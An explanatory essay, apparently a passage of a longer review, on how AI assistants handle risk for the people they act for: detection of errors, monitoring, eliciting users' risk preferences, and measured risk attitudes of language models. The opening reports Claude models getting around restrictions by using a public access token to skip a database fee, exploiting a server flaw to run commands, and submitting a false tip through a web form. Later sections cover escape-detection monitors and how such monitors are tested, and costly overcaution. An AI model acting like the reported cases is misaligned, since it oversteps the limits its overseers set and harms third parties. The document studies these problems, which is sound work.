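The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). In another, Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. In a third, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude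 can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

More risk aversion might have prevented some of these cases, if the model had recognised that working around the restriction could do harm. It probably wouldn't have prevented the false tip. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so it may never have considered that submitting the form was risky. A rule against submitting forms on real websites would have prevented the tip, however risk-averse the model was.

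In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is the same approach as in the subscription example, where the delegate should take the safe option while detection is slow and return to the more valuable one when detection improves. Training the models to be more risk-averse would have been a cruder response, since it would also have affected tasks where an error could do no harm.

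### Does extra caution count the same harm twice?

Suppose the company in the subscription example takes 30 days on average to notice a mistake. The full job is then worth $60, $10 more than the safe option. An assistant that has already allowed for the 30 days might subtract another $15 because its mistakes are hard to detect, which would count the delay twice. It would then choose the safe option and cost the company $10 on average.

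A delegate that doesn't know how long detection takes has a reason to be more careful than the average daily chance of detection suggests. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be 10 days or 110. The expected wait is 60 days, so the full job is worth $30 and even a risk-neutral assistant should decline it. But if the assistant averaged the two daily chances of detection instead, it would get about 5.5%, which implies a wait of only 18 days and makes the job seem worth $72.

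If the delegate has no good estimate of how many errors people miss, a wider margin may be a sensible stopgap, as it is when an irreversible action rests on a doubtful estimate. But too much caution is also hard to detect. Suppose the company would notice mistakes after two days on average, so that the full job is worth $88. An assistant that always took the certain $50 would have a perfect record, but it would cost the company $38 on every job. The company would have more trouble noticing this loss than a wrong subscription, which at least appears on a bill, because savings that the assistant never made don't appear anywhere.

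### Improving detection instead

When mistakes last 60 days on average, extra risk aversion can at best make the assistant take the certain $50. Better monitoring can make the full job worthwhile again. If monitoring reduced the average to two days, the job would be worth $88, so the company should be willing to pay up to $38 per job for it. Even a single review can be enough. If somebody checked the subscriptions after five days and caught 80% of the remaining mistakes, the average mistake would last about 16 days and the job would be worth about $74, so the review would be worthwhile if it cost less than $24.

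A delegate can make its own errors easier to find. The assistant could send the company a list of the subscriptions it changed and say which changes it was least sure about. Haiku 4.5 made its error harder to find when it left the name and contact fields of the tip form empty. If it had labelled the tip as an automated test and given an address at Anthropic, any reader could have reported the problem immediately.

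Some monitoring prevents harm as well as shortening it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. In the subscription example, this kind of blocking would reduce the 10% chance of a costly mistake, while a later review would reduce only how long the mistake lasts.

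Monitoring has drawbacks too, because it can flag many harmless actions. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first scan flagged about 2.3 million for every serious incident the company eventually confirmed. Claude read the flagged transcripts, presumably because there were too many for people to read. If a live monitor blocked harmless actions that often, users would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

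It is also hard to know how well a monitor works. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic tested its newer tools on the cases in the October report, the tools blocked all of them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test gives little evidence of how well the tools would catch kinds of error that nobody has found. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the report by calling for independent verification of AI systems. Outsiders could usefully check a monitor by planting kinds of error that its designers hadn't seen and measuring what share it caught. A developer could then use that share to correct its models' recorded error rates and set the penalties in their training.

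## Can a delegate learn its principal's risk attitude?

The examples so far mostly assume that a delegate knows its principal's α or can learn it by asking. In practice, the answer depends on how the delegate asks. Many people look cautious on one test and bold on another, so two assistants that questioned the same user differently could reach opposite conclusions about how much risk she wants to take.

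### One person, several attitudes

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) called this problem *The risk elicitation puzzle*. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* describes a comparison of six tests in which 88% of people switched between risk-averse and risk-seeking at least once. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) describes another comparison, of the Holt–Laury price list, a second lottery task and a general question about willingness to take risks. Any two of these classified only 55% to 56% of people the same way, as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

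Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was about 0.1 or less between self-reports and behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. They estimated the *reliability* of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

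When a lottery test has a reliability of 0.25, a delegate should discount most of the difference between its principal's score and the average. Suppose the average user makes five safe choices on a price list and the principal makes nine. The best guess about her lasting attitude is six safe choices, a quarter of the way from five to nine. Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent, but she would have to take it about five times before her average score was as reliable as her answer to a single question about her willingness to take risks.

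Noise explains only part of the disagreement between lottery tasks and self-reports. Correcting for noise means dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which raises a correlation of 0.1 only to 0.1/√(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.26. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure partly different things. Some researchers cited by Zhu and colleagues suggest that people answering a general question about risk think of recklessness in real life, while lottery tasks measure how they react to a spread of payoffs.

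People do seem to have a lasting underlying attitude to risk. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general factor that combines 39 measures. When 109 people took the tests again six months later, their scores on this factor had a reliability of 0.85. But few users would take 39 tests to set up an assistant. Attitudes to unknown odds, which a delegate will often face, may also be less stable. Zhu and colleagues report an experiment in which 85% of people kept the same attitude to known odds over two months, but only 57% did so for unknown odds.

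### A few broad classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a user's *stated* preferences, which she reports, from her *revealed* preferences, which best explain what she does, and her *deep* preferences, which would best satisfy her values. Stated and revealed preferences can conflict, as when a user calls herself adventurous but reaches the airport hours early. Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because they are the hardest to elicit, and they consider it unclear whether a delegate should follow stated or revealed preferences. For example, someone who regrets her gambling might want an assistant to follow her stated preferences.

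Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against fitting a model to each user's choices between pairs of imaginary gambles, even though labs already train language models on people's ratings in a similar way. Holt and Laury found that imaginary stakes can make people look bolder than they are. Estimates of risk aversion also shift with the size of the payoffs, the probabilities, and whether the wording mentions gains or losses. Different tests rank people differently, so a delegate may not be able to tell which of two users is more cautious. A model that fits such noisy answers closely will *overfit*, reproducing the noise and predicting new choices badly.

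Observing the user's actual choices avoids the imaginary stakes of hypothetical questions, but an assistant can easily read too much into those choices. If it had access to her trading app, it might conclude that she preferred the shares she bought to thousands of others she never looked at.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with one question: how willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10? The answer puts the user in one of five classes, and developers decide in advance how an assistant should behave for each. Their example is how long before an international flight the user should reach the airport:

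| Class | Answer | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | 6 hours |
| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | 4 hours |
| Default | 4–6 | 3 hours |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | 2 hours |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | 1 hour |

The assistant can then adjust how much risk it takes in each area of life as it learns more. If a user likes to reach the airport late, the assistant can book tighter connections for her without taking more risk with her pension.

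The question comes from a survey of 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. People's attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5 with one another, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. Their answers also predicted their behavior in experiments with real payoffs.

Broad classes also make sense because small errors in estimating a principal's α lose her little of the gain from a risky investment. The formula for the lost share, (1 − 1/k)², gives a loss of less than 3% if the delegate overestimates α by a fifth and about 6% if it underestimates α by a fifth. Finer calibration could recover no more than these losses, and the data are probably too noisy to support it.

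The danger is putting someone in the wrong class. People repeat their answers more consistently in self-reports than in lottery tasks, but given the low correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues found, self-reports may consistently measure something other than how people want an assistant to gamble. A general attitude is also a poor guide to how often people take risks, according to *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*. And a user may arrive at the airport six hours early because she is flying to her sister's wedding, not because she is risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer the scheme as a starting point and say that it needs more research.

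### Choices or instructions?

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated and revealed preferences. The 267 American adults they analysed first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, usually because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with closer average payoffs and more possible outcomes. The other six tested for patterns like Allais's, which expected utility theory can't explain.

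The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the agent's. Their bonus could depend on one of the agent's choices or one of their own.

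Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a subject's first 13 choices or her written prompt, and had it predict the 13 new choices. The share it got right is the *match rate*:

| Type of question | Number | Match rate from choices | Match rate from prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Allais-type | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

The choices were therefore slightly more informative. With only two of a subject's choices on hard or Allais-type questions, Claude did about as well as with her prompt. With two choices on easy questions, it reached only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

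Most of the gap seems to come from the subjects' difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject from her first 13 choices. A second copy of Claude that saw only this prompt matched 73% of her new choices, which was not statistically significantly different from the 74%. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. The subjects wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of getting it, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". An assistant could perhaps draft a description of its user's risk attitude from her past choices and ask her to correct it, though the experiment didn't test whether her corrections would help.

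When people's choices fitted expected utility theory, Claude matched them almost as well from a written prompt as from their earlier choices. Each Allais-type pattern in a subject's first set of choices lowered the match rate by about 4.1 percentage points when Claude had her prompt, and by 2.6 when it had her choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more to explain. In the bus-ticket example, Alice only needs to describe how much she values different amounts of money, but Bob also has to describe how he weights probabilities, which few people could do in a short note.

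The better method also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When subjects had to pick which method an agent would use, 56% of those for whom the method made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the method they expected to work at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Users who are allowed to choose how to teach an assistant may therefore not choose the better method.

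Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4, except that prompts written by GPT-5.4 were no better than the subjects' own. With Claude's prompts, it matched 74%. When the models had both kinds of information and these pointed to different choices, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the two companies train their models. If so, a user who says one thing and does another may get a different risk attitude from each company's assistant, even though no one has decided which attitude is right.

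### What a match rate shows

The 74% match rate is less impressive given that Claude matched 65% of choices with no information about the subject. If it got nearly all of the easy questions right in that case, as it did with more information, it must have matched about 59% of the others. Seeing the subject's earlier choices raised that share to about 70%.

It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose someone picks her usual option 80% of the time. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a delegate that always chose her usual option would match only 80% of her choices.

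None of the new questions in the experiment exactly repeated an earlier one, so we can't tell from its match rates how consistent the subjects were. If they would have repeated their answers to the harder questions only 58% of the time, they picked their usual option about 70% of the time, and Claude was already matching their answers as often as anyone could. If they would have repeated their answers 82% of the time, the best possible match rate was 90%, and Claude had covered only about a third of the distance from 59% to 90%. Asking each question twice would have helped to distinguish these cases.

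Some evidence suggests that a more sophisticated method wouldn't have learned much more from the same 13 choices. A standard economic model with a single coefficient of risk aversion for each person matched 75%, about the same as Claude. Ellis and Huang got similar results from a more complex theory that can accommodate the Allais choices. A richer description of each person's attitude didn't noticeably improve the predictions, which fits the case for broad classes.

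A match rate also counts every mismatch equally. Suppose one delegate gets three of 13 choices wrong, and each mistake leaves the principal with something worth 10 cents less to her than her own choice. Another gets only one wrong, but that mistake leaves her with something worth $5 less. The first has a match rate of 77% and the second 92%, but the first serves her much better. For a delegate that will handle real money, it would be more useful to report how much value the principal loses through its mistakes.

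Matching the user's choices can even be the wrong aim. If a tired user picks a lottery that is worse in every respect, a delegate that predicts this gets credit for copying a mistake. The new lotteries were also much like the old ones, and only two raised the stakes tenfold, so the results are weak evidence that an assistant could use a user's small bets to predict her choices about a mortgage.

### How well people instruct their agents

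Choosing lotteries is simpler than most of what people delegate. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write two prompts for AI agents negotiating over a used Toyota, one for a buyer and one for a seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide if they agreed. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked, and their bonuses depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

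Everyone therefore had the same goal and the same underlying model, yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics, which the agents had no access to, explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the prompts explained about 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals *machine fluency*.

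They argue that this design rules out differences in risk aversion as an explanation, because everybody wants to win as much as possible. That seems slightly too strong, since a cautious participant might tell her agent to settle for a modest share to avoid losing the deal. Even if both caution and skill contributed to the differences, a delegate that sees only the prompt has trouble separating them. A user who writes "don't lose the deal" may be risk-averse, or she may not have thought about what to say when the other side makes a low offer. An assistant that treated every clumsy instruction as evidence of the user's risk attitude would serve the least fluent users worst.

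### Guessing from a description

A new user may have given an assistant no choices to learn from and no useful instructions. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that AI agents never observe a user's true preferences and must rely on substitutes such as prompts, past behaviour and demographic information. The evidence suggests demographics are a poor substitute.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery choices from 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and had the models choose as that person would. They then estimated a coefficient γ for the real and simulated choices, using the utility function

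u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

This is *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that the attitude stays the same when all the payoffs grow in proportion. A risk-neutral person has a γ of 0, and someone with square-root utility has a γ of 0.5. The averages were:

| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
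| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models were too risk-averse in every case except for o1-mini in Hong Kong, even though the prompt told them to compare expected values. For example, one lottery in the Sydney survey had an even chance of paying 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. Its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 with the real participants' average γ, 5.6 with o1-mini's, and only 1.7 with GPT-4o's.

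Prompting in Chinese made the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing less accurate, although most of the original answers were in Chinese. With GPT-4o, the figure for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95. The simulated attitudes also had a similar spread in every city, whereas the real distributions varied more in shape. Song and colleagues conclude that the models applied much the same attitude everywhere. Newer models may estimate the averages better, but a delegate that knew the average for people of its principal's age and income would still have to guess how she differs from them.

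Models can also turn a description into a stereotype. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested two small open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, on 400 invented people. When asked to classify each person's attitude as an investor, Llama labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. It also invested somewhat less in shares for the women when allocating $10. But when it chose between gambles and sure amounts while playing each person, the differences between men and women disappeared, as did those between age groups. OLMo showed the same pattern.

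The experiment shows that a model can label someone cautious and then take the same gambles for her as it would for anyone else, which a developer who tested only the labels would miss. Because the people were invented, the experiment can't show how often the models were right.

Acting on a stated risk attitude seems easier. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct eight descriptions of a character's attitude to risk and intention to seek or avoid it. In a foraging game with predators, the model took more risk as the descriptions became more risk-seeking. This shows that it ordered the attitudes correctly, but not that it took as much risk as a person with each attitude would want. An assistant can at least get a similar description by asking a new user how she feels about risk, rather than assuming she is timid because she is a 55-year-old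 woman.

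## What risk preferences do language models show, and can they be changed?

An assistant that knows little about its user still has to decide how much risk to take for her. Unless its instructions specify this, it acts on the *default risk attitude* it acquired in training. Researchers have measured this default in dozens of models, and their results conflict, sometimes for the same model.

The most detailed measurements come from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster. In June 2026, they gave twelve models a long series of choices between two investment portfolios. The prompt stated only each portfolio's expected annual return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer A or B immediately. In one pair, the first portfolio had an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the second had an expected return of 12% with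 a standard deviation of 20%.

### Reading a risk attitude from token scores

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. At the sampling setting Buchanan and Foster used, the probability of each token is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the gap between the scores for A and B determines the odds of A over B. If A's score is higher by 2, the model is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to answer A as B.

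Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choices. They have to infer how strong a person's preference is from the person's choices, but they can read an open-weight model's preference strength directly from its internal numbers, which anyone can inspect.

Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has a utility of

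V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The bracket is the average squared return, and β measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral chooser has a β of 0. They also assume that the gap between the two scores is proportional to the difference in utility:

gap = κ(V_A − V_B)

κ measures how strongly the model responds to a given difference, and a regression estimates both κ and β. For example, if one more point of return raises A's score by 0.5, and 100 more units of average squared return lower it by 0.2, then κ is 0.5 and β is (0.2/100)/0.5, or 0.004.

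OpenAI and Anthropic did not reveal these scores for their models, so Buchanan and Foster asked those models each question 20 times and estimated β from how often the models chose each portfolio.

Many models also favour whichever option comes first, so every pair appeared in both orders. Suppose a model's preference for the riskier portfolio adds 1.0 to that portfolio's score, and being listed first adds 1.5 to either portfolio's score. The riskier portfolio then leads by 2.5 when it comes first and trails by 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 1.0, the preference without the effect of position.

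### Twelve risk-averse models

All twelve models had a positive β. The estimates ran from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. To see what such numbers mean, take a portfolio that returns 12% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. The table shows the sure return that would be worth as much to each of six models, and how often each would choose this portfolio over one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, leaving aside the order of the options:

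| Model | β | Equally good sure return | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 9% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 8% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 7% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 3% | 48% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.1% | 40% |

A principal would therefore get quite different portfolios depending on which company's model she used. She also needs to know κ, because β shows only where a model is indifferent. Llama 3.1 8B has a much higher β than Gemma 4, but its κ is nearly forty times smaller, so it would choose her portfolio almost at random, however precisely she had measured its risk aversion.

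These models were also not especially timid. In the example with returns of 5% and 12%, all twelve estimates favour the riskier portfolio.

In most respects the choices were coherent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. The models also rarely showed cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A delegate with such preferences would be easy to exploit, because someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with. Eleven of the models avoided cycles in more than 95% of the cases where one could have occurred, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 86%.

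None of the twelve models is among the strongest in use now, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The specific coefficients will soon be of only historical interest, if they aren't already, but the measurement problems that Buchanan and Foster found are likely to last longer.

### Order, wording and a useless third option

For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model chose the same position on the list in both orders, and so chose by position rather than by portfolio. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs constructed to be about equally good.

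The order in which options are listed mostly affects a model's choice when it is nearly indifferent between them, but its principal may have a clear preference. For example, a model with a β of about 0.0045 is indifferent between a portfolio returning 8% with a standard deviation of 10% and one returning 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. For a principal with a β of 0.001, the second is better by the equivalent of about three percentage points of return. If a broker's website listed the safer portfolio first, that could be enough to make the model choose it for her.

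Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should also make no difference, but it changed the odds between the original two in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which correspond to the odds changing by factors of roughly 1.2 and 15. Llama scored higher because its preferences are so weak that nothing changes its odds much. Dividing the shifts by κ converts them into returns, and by that rough measure the third portfolio moved Llama's preference by about four points and Gemma's by about two.

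The wording of the question mattered even more for some models. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a compact list of the two portfolios, and with a paraphrase that replaced words such as "choose" with "select". They got these values of β:

| Model | Main wording | Compact list | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
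| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

The most risk-averse of the seven models is different for each wording. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral when the same numbers appear in a list, while Gemma 4 hardly changes. So it seems reasonable to say that Gemma 4 has an attitude to portfolio risk, but Llama 3.1 8B may not have one.

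### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o's measured risk preference depends heavily on the test. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, it was one of the more risk-averse models. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found it risk-neutral, because the sure amounts it treated as equal to a gamble were close to the gamble's expected value. When Song and colleagues had it choose as particular people would, it was more risk-averse than the real people.

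"Risk-neutral" can also mean different things. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gave several models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, and all of them scored as risk-neutral, which on that test means a middling total. One question's options include $1,000 in cash and a 50% chance of $5,000. A person with square-root utility would value that gamble at $1,250, half its average payoff, and would still prefer it to the cash. A model can therefore pick the gamble, earn the extra point for risk-taking and be quite risk-averse in the economist's sense.

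Real differences between tests probably matter too. A lottery with stated probabilities looks like an arithmetic problem, which is naturally solved by calculating the expected value. A portfolio with a standard deviation looks like a question for a financial adviser, and much financial advice warns against volatility. A model trained on both kinds of text might give a risk-neutral answer to the first and a cautious answer to the second without having a single underlying attitude to risk. This is a guess, but it fits the large effects of wording, and it may help explain why Mikaelson and colleagues found most of the newest models near risk neutrality on Holt–Laury lotteries.

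### Drones, patients and portfolios

If models only had risk attitudes specific to each kind of task, their ranking by risk aversion should change from one kind to another. Bowen Sun and colleagues tested this in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by giving six models from 2025 and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in a wind they couldn't observe, assigning a level of urgency to a patient whose vital signs kept changing, and dividing money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

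In each task, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues sorted its decisions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve that gives the expected decision at each danger rating. They use the curve's average height to measure risk attitude. This is meant to distinguish a model that is cautious because it thinks the wind is dangerous from one that is cautious even in wind it considers mild.

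Most of the models were very consistent within a task. For a given danger rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average, and the least consistent model, Grok 4, did so 80.3% of the time.

All six models ranked in the same order for boldness on the medical and financial tasks. The drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two because Grok 4 was the boldest model on the drone task and the most cautious on the others. The remaining five models ranked identically on all three tasks. Excluding Grok 4 because it doesn't fit the pattern makes the agreement look stronger, but even allowing for the removal of any one of the six models, random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 tries. Most of these models therefore seem to be consistently bolder or more cautious than one another.

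The method removes differences in belief, but not in what the models count as a bad outcome. The medical task's scoring penalised underestimating a patient's urgency more than overestimating it, so a model that cared only about its average score would also have looked cautious. In the drone task, pilots rated the danger after the flight. A bold pilot that had hit several walls might then rate the course as more dangerous, so its decisions would partly explain its rating, rather than its rating explaining its decisions.

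Sun and colleagues also found that the models clustered near the middle of the human range, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. They suggest that training on many people's feedback averages out the extremes. Part of the difference in spread comes from the small number of models, though, because six people picked at random from a bell-shaped distribution would typically span only about half the range of a hundred.

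### Foraging alone and in pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Noah Okada and colleagues compared a model with people in a game where players choose among nine locations. Location x earns x² points, but the chance of a predator attack, which takes away 10 points, rises with x. Players have to learn that chance from experience. The 764 people settled at location 4.94 on average, while 100 copies of Llama-3.3-70B with no assigned character settled at 4.26. Predators caught the copies on 24% of rounds and the people on 33%. The copies' extra caution did not reduce their earnings, which were 11.6 points per round, compared with 11.4 for the people.

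The copies' fitted risk attitudes varied a little more than half as much as people's. That seems like a lot for copies of one model, but each copy had faced different attacks while learning.

Okada and colleagues then gave 800 copies cautious, neutral or bold characters and paired them up. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. Both members moved towards each other, as people do, but the more cautious member gave way more:

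| | Steps moved by the cautious member | Steps moved by the bold member |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Copies of Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Suppose two business partners each have an assistant, and the assistants must agree on how to invest a shared fund. If the assistants behaved like these agents, the cautious partner would end up further from what she wanted than if the partners had talked it over themselves. However, this game gave high rewards for boldness, so the cautious agents had a good reason to accept more risk. Okada and colleagues also tested only one model, and a newer one may negotiate differently.

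### Does safety training make models timid?

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) argue in *AI as Decision-Maker* that models' caution is partly a side effect of training them to be harmless, helpful and honest. They measured the risk preferences of 50 models available by January 2025. The preferences varied enormously, and some models staked everything on gambles that others refused. Most of those models are now obsolete, but the paper also reports an experiment on the cause of the caution.

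Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model with few ethical constraints, on 178 examples of good and bad answers, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb or agreeing to do so. Before and after the training, they told the model that it had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. Mistral bet $5.65 on average before the training and $1.05 afterwards. When it had $100 instead, its average bet fell from $58.75 to nothing.

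Ouyang and colleagues repeated the training with four other models, including GPT-4o. They estimate that a 10% increase in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

They also conclude that instructions can't easily override this caution. They told different versions of Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and got these average bets out of $10:

| Version of Mistral | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
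|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $8.16 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Trained to be harmless | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Trained to be harmless, helpful and honest | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row supports them, but the middle one doesn't. The version trained only to be harmless followed the instructions better than the original, betting more when told to love risk and less when told to avoid it. A model that bets nothing whatever it is told may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The full training also reduced Mistral's accuracy on a test of recognising sentiment from 70% to 17%, which suggests that it damaged abilities unrelated to risk. The other four models' sentiment scores stayed about the same, so this kind of damage can't explain their added caution.

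Ouyang and colleagues also compared the original 50 models with a public ranking of model safety. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but on two of the tasks the safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation. Safety training also does not seem to always make models timid. Developers have since put far more effort into it than anyone put into Mistral-7B, yet the results of Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newest models are not the most risk-averse. It seems likely that crude training on refusals teaches a small model to avoid anything that sounds dangerous, including gambles, and that better training can prevent this.

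In another experiment, closer to real work, Ouyang and colleagues had versions of a model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and forecast how much the companies would invest. Light ethical training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavy training made them too low. A forecast expresses a belief rather than an attitude to risk, so a developer who tested the model only on lotteries with stated odds would miss this source of caution.

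### Changing the attitude with a prompt

The easiest way to change a model's risk attitude is to tell it what attitude to take. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, prompts with a cautious tone made every model more risk-averse, and those with an aggressive tone made every model less so. The characters that Okada and colleagues wrote for their agents had large effects. Agents given the cautious character foraged at location 3.1 on average, while agents given the bold character foraged at 7.2. Predators caught the bold agents on 58% of rounds, four times as often as they caught the cautious ones.

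In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) studied what they call the *manipulability of risk aversion* in language models. They examined how models' risk aversion responds to roles, gender and uncertainty, and whether it changes in the same way people's does. They report that DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite showed some alignment with human preferences.

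Prompting a model to take more or less risk is easier than getting it to take a specific amount. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, describing a personality to GPT-4o changed how it gambled but often failed to produce the behaviour the researchers wanted. They propose using reinforcement learning to search for prompts that produce it. Similarly, a principal who asks for "moderate" risk cannot know what β the word will produce.

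Instructions about risk can also affect choices where risk attitude shouldn't matter. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $50 to a bidder. If she bids $45 and the highest rival bid is $47, she loses an item she could have had for $47. If the highest rival bid is $40, she pays $40 whether she bids $45 or $50. Bidding below $50 can make her miss a worthwhile purchase but can't lower the price she pays if she wins, so she should bid $50 however risk-averse she is.

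Without instructions about risk, the models bid 2.67 too low on average. The researchers then gave them risk attitudes to adopt, with examples, such as telling a risk-neutral model that it would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Models told to be risk-averse bid 4.71 too low. Claude bid 8.40 too high when told to be risk-seeking, and so risked paying more for an item than it was worth. Telling the models to be risk-neutral helped slightly, reducing the average error to 1.82.

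The models did the same in deferred acceptance, a procedure that can match students to schools. Honest rankings are best in this procedure, whatever one's attitude to risk. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the measure of bad play from 4.2% to 18.8%, and even telling them to be risk-neutral made them play worse.

The models seem to have bid low because they treated the attitude as a timid character to play. A person who tells her assistant that she hates risk may therefore get timid behaviour in negotiations and auctions, where it only costs her money. She might do better to state a trade-off for one kind of decision, such as paying up to $40 more for a flight that is less likely to be cancelled.

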